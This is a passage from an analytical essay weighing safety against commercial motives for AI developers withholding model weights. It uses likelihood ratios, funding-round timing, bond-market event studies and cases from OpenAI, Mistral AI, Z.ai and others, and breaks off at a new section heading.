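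The predicted fall in openness is more robust than the predicted later rise. If some of the customer's experience carries over to the rival's model, the customer is harder to keep, and at the illustrative values Dominate disappears once the carry-over rate passes about 0.018 (k itself never exceeds 0.267). The developer then opens early, closes later and never reopens. The model also assumes that the customer always buys the developer's own hosted service. Competition from other hosts, such as Zhipu faced on OpenRouter, would make Harvest much less profitable than it appears in the table.

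The model links openness to price, so this prediction is easy to check against public records. A commercially motivated developer that moves from Harvest to Defend closes its model without changing its fee, and one that moves on to Dominate reopens its model and cuts its fee at the same time. Fear of misuse gives no reason for openness and price to move together. But Xu and colleagues warn that marketing or differences in capability can produce the same patterns. They propose measuring k directly by randomly assigning application teams different amounts of experience with one model and comparing what new tasks then cost them, though they have not run the experiment.

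### Observations that separate the explanations

Unless k is measured, the commercial explanation fits both developers that open their models and developers that close them. The table lists six other observations that constrain it more, with the strongest reply to each.

| Observation | Favors the safety explanation if the company | Favors the commercial explanation if the company | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
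| When it closes models | Closes up after tests find a dangerous skill | Closes up after it pulls ahead or locks in customers | A flagship is usually the most dangerous model and the most valuable one |
| An equally capable open model appears | Opens its own model or loosens access | Changes nothing while the model still sells | A second free model may add risk, and the first may be weaker in the skill that matters |
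| Details useless to attackers | Publishes them | Withholds the ones that would help a rival | Secrecy about training may be meant to avoid speeding up careless rivals |
| Vetted safety researchers ask for access | Gives them the weights, or versions without safeguards | Gives them what customers get | Copies leak |
| Lawmakers propose rules | Backs rules that would cost it as much as its rivals | Backs rules that would fall mainly on others | A careful company may oppose a badly drafted rule |
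| Others share its view of risk but run a different business | Is about as open as they are with equally capable models | Is as open as its own business rewards | People may choose a business that suits their beliefs |

### Danger or market position

The best recent evidence on when companies close models comes from Zhipu, also called Z.ai. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned on August 14, 2026 that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. Only selected security partners would have access until then. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out in June. In the model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai wrote that cyber skill "developed faster than we expected" in later training and that the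 model more than doubled its predecessor's results on exploitation benchmarks. Z.ai's market position can't have changed nearly as much in two months, so danger explains the delay better than market position does.

But concern about safety explains only the two-week delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) recounts that Z.ai then published the weights under the permissive MIT license, having acknowledged that it could not control what people did with them. In October, a team writing for Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* series showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai had also sought this skill, since Axios reports that it trained the model on cyber tasks in controlled environments. That fits awkwardly with the model card's heading, "Emergent Cyber Capability". A two-week hold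 is also a small sacrifice, and it brings headlines about how capable the model is. The episode suggests that Z.ai was concerned enough about harm to delay the release but not enough, at that level of danger, to keep the weights closed.

The argument that market position explains why developers close their models rests more on prediction. According to *Open Weight Durability* (2026), a blog post, companies publish weights while they trail and stop when they lead, even if the people running them sincerely favor openness. The post cites Meta as an example and predicts that a Chinese developer whose models beat Claude and GPT would withhold its weights. The Chinese developer Moonshot has come closest to testing this. In July 2026 its Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one evaluator's front-end coding tests, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes,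 and Moonshot published the weights anyway. The prediction is still open because a lead in one kind of coding is not an overall lead.

A company may also respond to danger without closing a model. Bengio and colleagues note that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This shows that danger affects what developers do, but it is little evidence of whether they would have published the weights of a safer model.

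### Marginal risk and the gap between open and closed models

The marginal risk of a release depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI measures this gap with an index that combines many benchmarks. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed ones, compared with three months in an earlier estimate covering 2023 to October 2025. The four-month figure is lenient because it counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher outright, the gap is six months. The gap was 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

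Government testers mostly find similar or larger gaps. In the spring of 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as a closed model six months older, and about as capable on cyber as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which is four months older. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the same model four to seven months behind closed ones. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The latest estimate, which Epoch AI published on October 16, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber.

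Single benchmarks can give a very different impression. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. Kimi K3 outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a popular text leaderboard, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest closed models at cyber tasks. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guesses that it is about six months behind overall, and at least four months.

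Most of the known errors lead to underestimates of the gap between open and closed models. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI adds that closed developers don't always release their best models, possibly for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. However, AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models it tested, which may have made the gap look larger than it is. A reasonable range for late 2026 is four to eight months, and the true figure is more likely to be above it than below.

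With a gap that size, publishing a flagship's weights nearly always adds some risk, so keeping a flagship closed isn't evidence against the safety explanation on these grounds. Older models offer a better test. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and it scores 137.6 on Epoch AI's index. Within about six weeks, DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1, which scores 142.2. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scores 140.8. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but OpenAI had clearly published something about as capable as GPT-4.1. Yet Epoch AI still listed GPT-4.1 as available only through an interface in its spring 2026 data.

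OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-4.1 closed after an equal open model appeared is modest evidence against the view that it closed the model for safety alone. The evidence is only modest because preparing an old model for release takes work and earns little, so even a developer motivated by safety might not do it. Suppose the probability of publishing within a year of an equal open model appearing is 0.4 for a developer that closed its model purely for safety, and 0.1 for one that closed it purely for revenue. Staying closed then favors the commercial explanation by 0.9 to 0.6, a ratio of 1.5. Publishing the old model would have favored the safety explanation by a ratio of 4, so developers who want outsiders to believe them are passing up fairly strong evidence in their own favor.

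OpenAI could reasonably reply that the index measures general ability, and a model with an average score could still be unusually good at something harmful. OpenAI could also test gpt-oss with a public release in mind, whereas it built GPT-4.1 to run behind its own controls. The old weights might also help attackers find tricks that work on newer models from the same family. These replies are weaker for cyberattacks, where testers have compared models directly. The open models AISI tested rarely refused requests, and AISI easily got around the refusals. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, against an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. So by June 2026, publishing Opus 4.6 would have given attackers little they didn't already have. But AISI tested only cyber skills, so fear of biological misuse could still justify keeping the model closed.

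The test is informative from the arrival of an equally capable open model until the closed model is retired. A free equivalent reduces what the closed model can earn, but some commercial motive to keep it closed remains. In the model of Xu and colleagues, the developer cuts openness by almost four-fifths when it moves from Harvest to Defend, even though its rival is equally capable. Once a closed model has no paying customers left, neither motive explains much, and its weights may stay private because nobody at the company sees a reason to release them.

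### What the company withholds, and from whom

Details of how a developer trained its model are more useful to a rival than to someone planning an attack, so keeping them secret looks commercially motivated. The best counterargument is Anthropic's concern that publishing them could speed up careless developers.

Some behavior would still distinguish safety motives from commercial ones. A developer that feared only careless rivals would be willing to explain its methods in confidence to a regulator, and perhaps to a competitor it considered responsible. Xu and colleagues point out that confidential disclosure need not give competitors anything they can reuse, so fear of competition is also a poor reason to refuse it. A developer worried only about careless rivals would also stop guarding a method once those rivals had it. A company that still kept the method from responsible competitors would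 seem to be protecting a commercial advantage.

The model gives a reason to look at how reusable the information is. At its illustrative values, a commercial developer never restricts openness if what it publishes helps rivals less than about two-ninths as much as the authors first assume. Withholding something that would help neither rivals nor attackers therefore fits neither the commercial nor the safety explanation, and suggests a third motive, such as fear of lawsuits.

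A developer gives up less by sharing its weights with safety researchers than by publishing them, because the recipients are few and can sign agreements. Some research is impossible without the weights, and AISI gives the work of its own Model Transparency team as an example. A developer that keeps its weights private to prevent harm should want such work to go ahead, provided the researchers can keep the files secure, which is a reasonable condition given the leak of the first Llama weights. Refusing every arrangement, including supervised work on the developer's own machines, would be harder to justify on safety grounds. But a developer with commercial motives also has reason to grant access, since a few research partnerships are inexpensive and make it look good. Letting the researchers publish their findings without the company's approval would be stronger evidence of a safety motive,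 because it exposes the company to bad publicity.

### Rules and business models

A developer's position on a regulation is evidence of its motives only if the rule would hurt the developer under one explanation and not the other. A law requiring full openness doesn't distinguish the two explanations. In the example above, with k at 0.25, the law would cut a purely commercial developer's profit from 9.00 to 7.81, so that developer would oppose it, as would one that feared misuse.

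A closed developer has both safety and commercial motives to support restrictions on open-weight models. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned publicly about open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art. He could have been worried about attacks, about a cheap competitor, or both.

Closed developers' support for a rule that binds them but not their open rivals would be stronger evidence of a safety motive. The White House's voluntary framework is roughly of this kind. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, it provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed frontier models but reportedly does not cover open ones so far. However, a company gives up little by joining a framework it can leave at any time. Even costly rules can benefit a large company if smaller competitors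 can't afford to comply.

A company's commercial reasons to close or release a model depend on what it sells. A free model competes with what Anthropic and OpenAI sell but helps NVIDIA sell chips. Alibaba charges to host its own Qwen models, including some whose weights it gives away. Wide use of a model can also make its developer's tools the industry standard, a gain that *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) groups under "strategic market openness". If companies with such different incentives all held back models at the same level of danger, that would strongly support the safety explanation. Publicly visible behavior fits the commercial explanation better. The leading sellers of model access keep their best models closed, while some cloud and chip companies signed a July 2026 letter in favor of open weights.

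This evidence is weaker than it looks. The companies that publish weights have mostly trailed the leading closed developers, so they have rarely had to decide whether to release a model as dangerous as the best closed ones. Open and closed developers also differ in their views of risk, and those views may have come before their businesses. Someone who thinks powerful models are dangerous is more likely to start a company that sells supervised access than one that gives models away. To separate belief from interest, an outsider would have to find companies that shared a view of risk before they had anything to sell, or watch how one company's behavior changes when its business does.

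### Why comparisons tell more than single decisions

Inferring a motive from one closure involves guesswork, because nobody knows how often a company with a given motive, legal department and founder would have closed that particular model. With several decisions by the same company, an outsider can count how often it closed models under different conditions. Its lawyers, habits and general attitude to secrecy stay roughly the same from one release to the next, so they can't explain why it closed one model and opened another. Comparing companies at the same moment holds other things fixed, such as the law, the public mood and the available free alternatives. It is better still to combine the two comparisons. If one company starts closing its models when they gain a new skill, and competitors whose models have the same skill do not, the skill alone can't be the reason.

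The most useful evidence comes from models for which safety and profit favor different decisions. Suppose a developer motivated only by safety closes a dangerous model with probability 0.9 and a harmless one with probability 0.2, while a developer motivated only by money closes a profitable model with probability 0.9 and an unprofitable one with probability 0.2. Both are equally likely to close a model that is dangerous and profitable, so an outsider can't infer the motive from such closures, however many there are. Publishing a harmless model that would have been profitable is 8 times as likely under the safety motive as under the commercial one (0.8 versus 0.1). Closing a dangerous model that would have earned little is 4.5 times as likely (0.9 versus 0.2).

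Such cases can even show that either motive alone would have been enough for the decision, which a single closure cannot show. The table applies to a company that has closed a flagship model that was both dangerous and profitable.

| Harmless but profitable model | Dangerous but unprofitable model | What it suggests about the flagship |
|---|---|---|
| Opens | Closes | Safety alone was enough |
| Closes | Opens | Commerce alone was enough |
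| Closes | Closes | Either was enough |
| Opens | Opens | Both were needed |

We can infer a company's motive for closing its flagship from its decisions about other models only if it weighs danger and profit the same way each time, and the flagship may involve much more of both. The inference also requires models that are harmless but profitable, or dangerous but unprofitable, which companies seldom build. General-purpose models become more dangerous and more valuable together, because the ability to find flaws in software also helps programmers repair them, and programmers pay for that help. Specialized models are more likely to separate danger from profit. Cisco, which mainly sells networking equipment, has published the weights of models that search for vulnerabilities in code, The Next Web reports. For a company that sells access to a general model, a music generator or a translation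 system might be harmless and profitable, while a narrow biology model might be dangerous and unprofitable.

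## Timing around funding rounds, partnerships and rival releases

AI developers announce models and deals so often that many of the announcements fall close together by chance. Critics of a closure often point to such timing, as when a developer withholds a model, citing safety, and a few weeks later takes money from an investor who would profit from the model's scarcity. An outsider who wants to infer a motive from the dates first has to estimate how often they would fall this close together if the two decisions were unrelated.

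### Comparing a coincidence with chance

Finance researchers measure how news affects prices with event studies, which compare price changes in a fixed window of days around each event with changes on other days. Outsiders can study closures in a similar way. Before looking at any closures, they decide which deals count as financing events, which date to use for each deal, and how wide the window is. They then list all of a developer's closures, including those nobody found suspicious, and compare the number that fall inside a window with the number expected if the dates were random.

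Suppose a developer has four financing events a year, on random dates, and each has a window covering the 30 days on either side. Each window takes up 60 of the year's 365 days, so a closure unrelated to financing misses any given window with probability 0.836. It misses all four with probability 0.836⁴, or about 0.49, so it falls inside at least one about 51% of the time.

The assumption most generous to the critic is that a developer closing models for its investors would always do so inside a window. A closure inside a window then has a probability of 1 under the commercial explanation and 0.51 under the safety explanation, a likelihood ratio of only about 2 in favor of the commercial explanation. Few developers would time closures that consistently. If they closed models inside a window 70% of the time, the ratio would fall to 1.4.

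| Window on either side of each event | Chance that an unrelated closure falls inside | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 20% | 5.0 |
| 30 days | 51% | 2.0 |
| 60 days | 80% | 1.3 |
| 90 days | 93% | 1.1 |

A match between a closure and an event is stronger evidence when the time window is narrow. But companies negotiate deals for months, so a narrow window also misses closures that a deal caused.

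The timing of several closures by the same developer is better evidence of motive than the timing of one. If a developer that closes models for its investors would do so within a 30-day window 80% of the time, six closures out of six inside the window favor the commercial explanation by about 15 to 1. If one of the six falls outside it, the ratio drops to about 4 to 1. Few developers have made six separate decisions to close a model, though. A company that never opens anything has arguably made one such decision, and the dates of its later closures are simply its release dates.

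The 51% figure also depends on assuming that closures and deals are unrelated when the motive is safety, which is too generous to the critic. A stronger model attracts investors and gives a cautious developer more reason to hold it back, so the same training run can lead to both the deal and the closure. If deals cluster so tightly around new flagships that 75% of purely safety-motivated closures would fall inside a window, even a perfect match gives a ratio of only 1.3.

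Counting openings as well as closures helps correct for this. If financing pushes companies to close their models, closures should fall near financing events more often than openings do. If both cluster there equally, companies may just like to announce good news together.

### Seven announcements by OpenAI and Mistral AI

OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI are useful test cases because each has opened some models, closed others and signed deals with Microsoft. The table applies a 30-day window to seven of their announcements.

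| Date | Announcement | Deal | Days apart | Inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 14, 2019 | OpenAI withholds GPT-2 | OpenAI's for-profit arm | 25 | Yes |
| November 5, 2019 | OpenAI publishes GPT-2's full weights | Microsoft's first investment | 106 | No |
| June 11, 2020 | OpenAI sells access to GPT-3 | Microsoft's license | 103 | No |
| December 11, 2023 | Mistral AI keeps its Medium model closed | €385 million funding round | 0 | Yes |
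| December 11, 2023 | Mistral AI launches the open-weight Mixtral 8x7B | The same round | 0 | Yes |
| February 26, 2024 | Mistral AI keeps Mistral Large closed | Microsoft partnership | 0 | Yes |
| March 31, 2025 | OpenAI announces a future open-weight model | $40 billion funding round | 0 | Yes |

Three of the four closures fall inside a window, as do two of the three openings. There are too few cases for the difference to mean anything, and the sample is biased because several pairs of dates were included only after reporters had connected them. Still, the count doesn't show that financing goes with closure more than with opening. On the day Mistral AI confirmed its funding round, it released one model openly and kept a stronger one closed.

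### GPT-2 and OpenAI's for-profit arm

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full GPT-2 because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and published a much smaller version instead. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a company that could raise money from investors, with returns for the first of them capped at 100 times their investment. It said it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. On July 22, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion and would become its preferred partner for selling some of its technology.

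If OpenAI had closed GPT-2 to protect future income, it should have kept the model closed after Microsoft invested, whereas a fear of misuse would have let it release the model once the fear faded or others had built the same thing. OpenAI released the model in stages. In May it released a medium-sized version and gave the larger ones to selected partners. In August it released a version about half the full size, having by then spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It released the full weights on November 5 (Synced, 2019), more than three months after the investment.

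OpenAI justified releasing the full GPT-2 model partly on the grounds that it added little risk. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and respondents in a Cornell University survey had rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the version already public, at 6.91 against 6.72 on a 10-point scale. But OpenAI also reported that extremism researchers had shown GPT-2 could be retrained to write propaganda, and that its own detector, which caught about 95% of the full model's text, was not accurate enough to use alone.

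The order of events supports OpenAI. It had described the staged release in May, before Microsoft invested, and in August it still planned to publish the full model within a few months, so the investment doesn't seem to have changed the plan. If full release within nine months has a probability of 0.7 under the safety explanation and 0.35 under the commercial one, the likelihood ratio is 2 in favor of safety, which offsets the largest ratio the 25-day coincidence could give the critic. The ratio shouldn't be much higher than 2, because GPT-2 had little commercial value by then. OpenAI had no product to sell, and other developers had already released larger models. A company that wanted headlines about a dangerous model would also have been willing to release it nine months later.

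Outsiders can learn very little from the 25-day gap, because OpenAI had started on both decisions much earlier. Jack Clark, its policy director, told TechCrunch that the company had been discussing the new structure with everyone involved "for more than a year". Those discussions therefore began before OpenAI published GPT-1's weights in June 2018, so the plan to raise money did not immediately make it secretive. But OpenAI had also predicted in its Charter, written nearly a year before GPT-2, that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

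The two decisions also have an obvious common cause, which is scaling. GPT-2 had more than ten times as many parameters as GPT-1 and was trained on more than ten times as much data, and OpenAI wrote in March 2019 that it had decided to scale up much faster than it once planned. Scaling made the model's text convincing enough to worry about, and it cost more than a nonprofit could raise.

### GPT-3 and Microsoft's license

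On June 11, 2020, OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through a programming interface, at first to a limited group of customers. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights: selling access would pay for its research, safety and policy work; the models were so large and expensive to run that few organizations could have used the weights; and controlling access would let the company respond to misuse.

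Revenue came first on this list and misuse third. That order is weak evidence of OpenAI's priorities, but the admission that money was a reason is credible because it didn't make OpenAI look more cautious. OpenAI last updated the post on September 18, so some of the wording may date from after June. Four days later, OpenAI (2020) announced that Microsoft could use GPT-3 in its own products. OpenAI stressed that other customers would keep their access, while Microsoft (2020) emphasized that it would "exclusively license" the model.

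Paid access with the weights withheld fits both the safety and the commercial explanation. If OpenAI was worried about safety, we would also expect it to vet customers, and it did, reviewing each application before it could go live and promising to cut off harassment and spam. The exclusive license to Microsoft is harder to explain by safety. A developer worried about misuse has good reason to limit who gets a model, but it would choose licensees by their safeguards and add another if it were equally careful. Promising one company that its competitors won't get the same rights protects that company's market. The license probably added little danger, since Microsoft had already hosted the training on its own supercomputer, so it is evidence of a commercial motive but almost no evidence that OpenAI's safety concern was false.

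The 30-day window gives a misleading result for GPT-3. Microsoft's investment came 325 days before OpenAI closed the model, and the license came 103 days after, so the case counts as a miss. Yet OpenAI had written in July 2019 that it intended to license its technology to cover its costs, with Microsoft as the preferred partner. That statement links a deal to a closure more directly than the evidence for GPT-2, which counts as a hit. An analyst could turn the miss into a hit by counting the supercomputer that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in May 2020, at most 41 days before the release, but adding an event after seeing that the others missed would make the test meaningless.

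Scale is again the common cause. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI needed a cloud company's help to train it. The resulting model was worth selling and, according to OpenAI, harder to predict in use.

### Mistral Large and the deal that came later

Mistral AI had built its reputation on open weights, but its *Au Large* (2024) announced a flagship model, Mistral Large, that was available only as a paid service or by arrangement. It also announced a partnership to distribute the model through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft invested €15 million, which would convert into shares at Mistral AI's next funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Now a Microsoft partner, Mistral AI challenges OpenAI with three new LLMs* (2024). According to Fortune (2025), the partnership led critics to say that Mistral AI had abandoned its open-source ethos.

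A closure announced on the same day as a deal is weaker evidence about motive than it looks, because the company picks the date and has reason to announce a flagship model and its main distributor together. If a developer would combine the two announcements 40% of the time whatever its motive for the closure, the likelihood ratio can be at most 2.5. Treating the date as random would allow a ratio of about 90, since with four deals a year a random date has only about a 1% chance of matching one.

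The critics also had the order wrong, because Mistral AI's plan to restrict its strongest models predated its Microsoft deal. *Mistral.AI Strategic Memo*, the company's pitch to investors in the 2023 seed round, promised permissive licenses for some models while keeping the strongest "reserved for negotiated access". The Decoder reported the plan when the pitch became public. The round closed in June 2023 (Smith, 2023, *‘The economics of trading equity for compute are not great’*), about eight months before the Microsoft deal. By December, the company had carried out the plan, offering two models with open weights and a stronger one, Mistral Medium, as a service (*La Plateforme*, 2023). In its documentation for *Mistral Medium 1.0* (2023), it tells customers to get in touch if they want the weights.

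A deal can't have caused a plan to close a model if the plan came first, but it could have helped sustain the plan. Microsoft offered computing capacity and customers for what it called Mistral AI's "premium models", which made a closed flagship more rewarding. Mistral AI may already have hoped for some of those benefits when it wrote its pitch. An outsider who finds an early plan should therefore read the reasons given in it and date the motive from that plan.

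The pitch gives commercial reasons for reserving the best models. It says that Mistral AI would balance open source "with our economic interests", and it presents openness as good business too, because it would attract researchers, outside developers and customers who distrusted a model they couldn't inspect. This is close to the strategy of the developer with no safety concern described earlier. The pitch calls safety a "North star" and promises staged releases with outside testing beforehand, but it doesn't offer safety as a reason for reserving the best models.

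The 2024 announcement also gives no safety reason for withholding the weights, and it invites customers with sensitive uses to ask for them. A developer that had closed the model for fear of misuse would almost certainly have said so. If the probability of giving no safety reason is 0.1 under the safety explanation and 0.6 under the commercial one, the omission favors the commercial explanation by 6 to 1, several times more than the matching dates could. The model's strength explains both why Microsoft wanted to sell it and why Mistral AI didn't want to give it away. By Mistral AI's own benchmarks, it was second only to GPT-4 among models available through an API.

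### DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's return to open weights

A rival's release can also come before a developer moves toward openness. DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. Eleven days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a question-and-answer session that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness and needed a different open-source strategy. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025), he added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority. Asked about DeepSeek, he said OpenAI would keep less of a lead than before.

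On March 31, 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would publish an open-weight model within months. The same day, *New funding to build towards AGI* (OpenAI, 2025) announced a $40 billion investment, then the largest funding round ever for a private technology company, which valued OpenAI at $300 billion. If investors' money leads developers to close models, OpenAI's choice to announce an opening that day needs explaining. The simplest explanation is that investors care about more than scarcity. *Why OpenAI caved to open-source on the same day* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks, who thought OpenAI wanted to reach customers who won't use its hosted service, such as banks that keep their data on their own machines.

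Both explanations fit a decision to open a model after R1, because a capable free model lowers both the added risk of releasing another and the income that secrecy protects. The explanations might differ on which model the developer would open. Rao expected one that was "big, but not too big", because OpenAI could not afford to compete with its own paid products. A cautious developer would choose a model no more capable than those already free.

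In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss after testing it for dangerous uses. The larger version performed about as well as DeepSeek's latest R1, which was already free to download. OpenAI released GPT-5 the same month but kept its weights private. Releasing a model that only matches free competitors gives up little revenue and adds little risk, so OpenAI's choice is about as likely under a commercial motive as under a safety motive (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

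R1 may not have caused OpenAI's move toward openness. In January, Altman described openness as a subject already under discussion inside the company, and some of the people Goldman interviewed pointed to other pressures, including customers' demand for models they could move between machines and the approach of Meta's next Llama. Rao did not see the decision as mainly a reaction to DeepSeek. The general narrowing of OpenAI's lead may have both made R1 possible and made a fully closed strategy harder to defend. The timing does rule out a fall in the absolute danger of OpenAI's models as the explanation, since they did not become less capable between R1's release and the March announcement. A fall in their marginal risk or in the profit from secrecy could still explain the change.

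### How long the weights take to arrive

Some developers announce a model as open-weight and publish the weights later, so outsiders can measure the delay. RedMonk thinks such delays used to be mostly for safety reviews and are now much more likely to be commercial. Meta once published weights on the day of the announcement, but later took 96 days with one Llama release and never published the weights of its Behemoth model. Chinese developers usually take 10 to 14 days, while American ones often take 100 or more, if they publish at all.

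RedMonk offers no direct evidence of why the delays grew, and a long delay is compatible with either motive. Z.ai attributed its two-week hold on GLM-5.3 to the model's hacking skill, but Chinese developers typically take about that long. The hold is therefore weaker evidence of caution than it looked when compared only with Z.ai's market position, though Z.ai's warning and its selection of security partners were unusual. An outsider would need to know the delays for Z.ai's less dangerous models to show that fear of misuse lengthened this one.

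### What bond markets reveal

The most careful event study of open and closed releases is *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, first published in December 2025 and revised the next month. It examines how investors reacted to 47 major model releases from late 2022 to August 2025, 23 of them open and 24 closed. The study tracks yields on US government bonds, the annual return that buyers demand, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. Release dates come from the developers' own websites where possible.

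*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* finds that yields on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones, relative to their trend. The gap of 27 to 30 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.01). The rise around open releases alone is less certain (p between 0.04 and 0.08), and in some of the checks it is hard to distinguish from the trend. The average effect across all releases is close to zero.

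The windows overlap. With 47 releases and 31 trading days in each window, spread over about 700 trading days, the average day falls inside about two windows. The author used a regression that assumes overlapping effects add up, drew 5,000 sets of random placebo dates to see how often chance would produce such patterns, and dropped releases in pairs to check that no single one drove the result. The gap between open and closed releases survived most of these checks, although it lost statistical significance in some smaller samples and shrank with a five-day window.

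It is unclear what explains the gap between open and closed releases. Open models may lead more companies to borrow and invest, or bond buyers may expect faster growth, or greater danger, when a technology spreads freely. A causal reading also assumes that release dates are unrelated to anything else that moves yields, but they may coincide with other economic news. The closed models in the sample are more advanced on average and more often American, but neither splitting the releases by performance nor splitting the open ones by country produced a comparable gap.

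None of this directly shows why a developer closed a model. Bond buyers don't decide what OpenAI releases, and they would react the same way to a closure motivated by fear as to one motivated by greed if the economic consequences were the same. Evidence that closing a model raises the developer's own value would be more relevant to motive, because it would measure the commercial incentive, but the study's share-price evidence is too imprecise to show this. Shares in large American technology companies did somewhat worse around open releases than closed ones in 2023 and 2024, but much of the difference disappeared in the full sample, and OpenAI and Anthropic had no traded shares to measure.

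### Choosing the dates afterward

An outsider who already knows when a model closed can nearly always find a suspicious event around the same time. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round, for example, has several possible dates. Reuters reported talks with the Japanese investor SoftBank in January 2025. *OpenAI close to finalizing $40 billion SoftBank-led funding, Bloomberg News reports* (Pardesi, 2025) described the deal as nearly done on March 26, and OpenAI announced it on March 31. Altman's remark of January 31 falls inside a 30-day window around the reported talks but well outside one around the announcement. Anyone comparing Anthropic's share offering with its restriction of Mythos has a similar choice of dates.

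Counting more kinds of events has the same effect as counting more dates. If a developer has four financing events, four partnerships and four product launches a year, a random closure has an 88% chance of falling within 30 days of at least one of them. Rival releases are even more frequent. The bond study has 47 releases, or about 17 a year, and even if rivals made only 14 a year, a random date would have a 92% chance of falling within 30 days of one. "They closed it just after a competitor's launch" is therefore true of almost any closure, and its likelihood ratio can't exceed 1.1.

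The chance of a coincidence should be calculated with the widest window that would have prompted the accusation, which is easy to overlook. OpenAI LP was announced 25 days after GPT-2. With four random events a year, the chance that at least one falls within 25 days before or after a release is 45%. But a critic who would have been just as suspicious of a 60-day gap should use 60 days, which raises the chance to 80%.

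For future closures, an outsider can avoid choosing events and a time window to fit the result by publishing both in advance. For past closures, they can use a rule set by someone with no stake in the result, as the bond study did when it took its 15-day window from earlier research by Andrews and Farboodi. They can also have two people collect the deals and the closures separately, with neither seeing the other's list. Even with these precautions, a match in timing could still come from a common cause. A company's planning documents for the closure, like Mistral AI's pitch, are more useful than additional dates for ruling that out.

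## Public statements and costly commitments

Planning documents like Mistral AI's pitch seldom reach the public, but AI developers often explain their decisions publicly. Most of these explanations are easy to give whatever the real motive. They are evidence of motive mainly when the speaker would have preferred to say the opposite, or when the statement commits the speaker to an expense.

### What OpenAI said about GPT-4

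OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, without publishing its weights, size, training method, training data, or the computing power used to train it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as the reasons. Naming a commercial reason was fairly candid, but the statement doesn't show whether OpenAI needed both reasons to withhold this information or would have done so for either one alone.

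The next day, The Verge published an interview with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, about the two reasons. In *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, Vincent quotes him as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Sutskever said that nearly everyone at OpenAI had worked for a long time to build GPT-4 and that many companies wanted to do the same. He expected safety to matter more as models became more powerful.

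Sutskever's ranking of competition ahead of safety is much better evidence than the sentence in the report, because it doesn't make OpenAI look cautious. If safety alone had made OpenAI secretive, its chief scientist is very unlikely to have put competition first, so I assign that a probability of 0.05. If competition alone had made it secretive, he might have admitted it with probability 0.25, since most companies would still prefer to cite the nobler reason. The likelihood ratio is 5 in favor of the commercial explanation. It should perhaps be a little lower, because investors like to hear that a product is hard to copy, so the admission partly served OpenAI's interest. The ranking doesn't settle whether safety would have been enough without competition, but it probably wouldn't have been, since Sutskever placed the danger mostly in the future.

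Vincent also asked whether OpenAI was hiding its training data for fear of lawsuits. Sutskever answered that training data is technology, and he did not reply when asked if OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data. Lawyers often advise silence on such questions, so his silence is only weak evidence that fear of lawsuits was a third motive.

When Vincent asked why OpenAI had once shared its research, Sutskever said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." Less than two years later, Altman said OpenAI was on the wrong side of history for sharing too little. Each remark suited the company at the time, since OpenAI had the leading model in 2023 and faced a capable free rival in 2025. The two men may also have sincerely disagreed. But a company would probably say the convenient thing whether or not its leaders believed it, so neither remark should change an outsider's view of OpenAI's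 motives much.

### The open-weights letter

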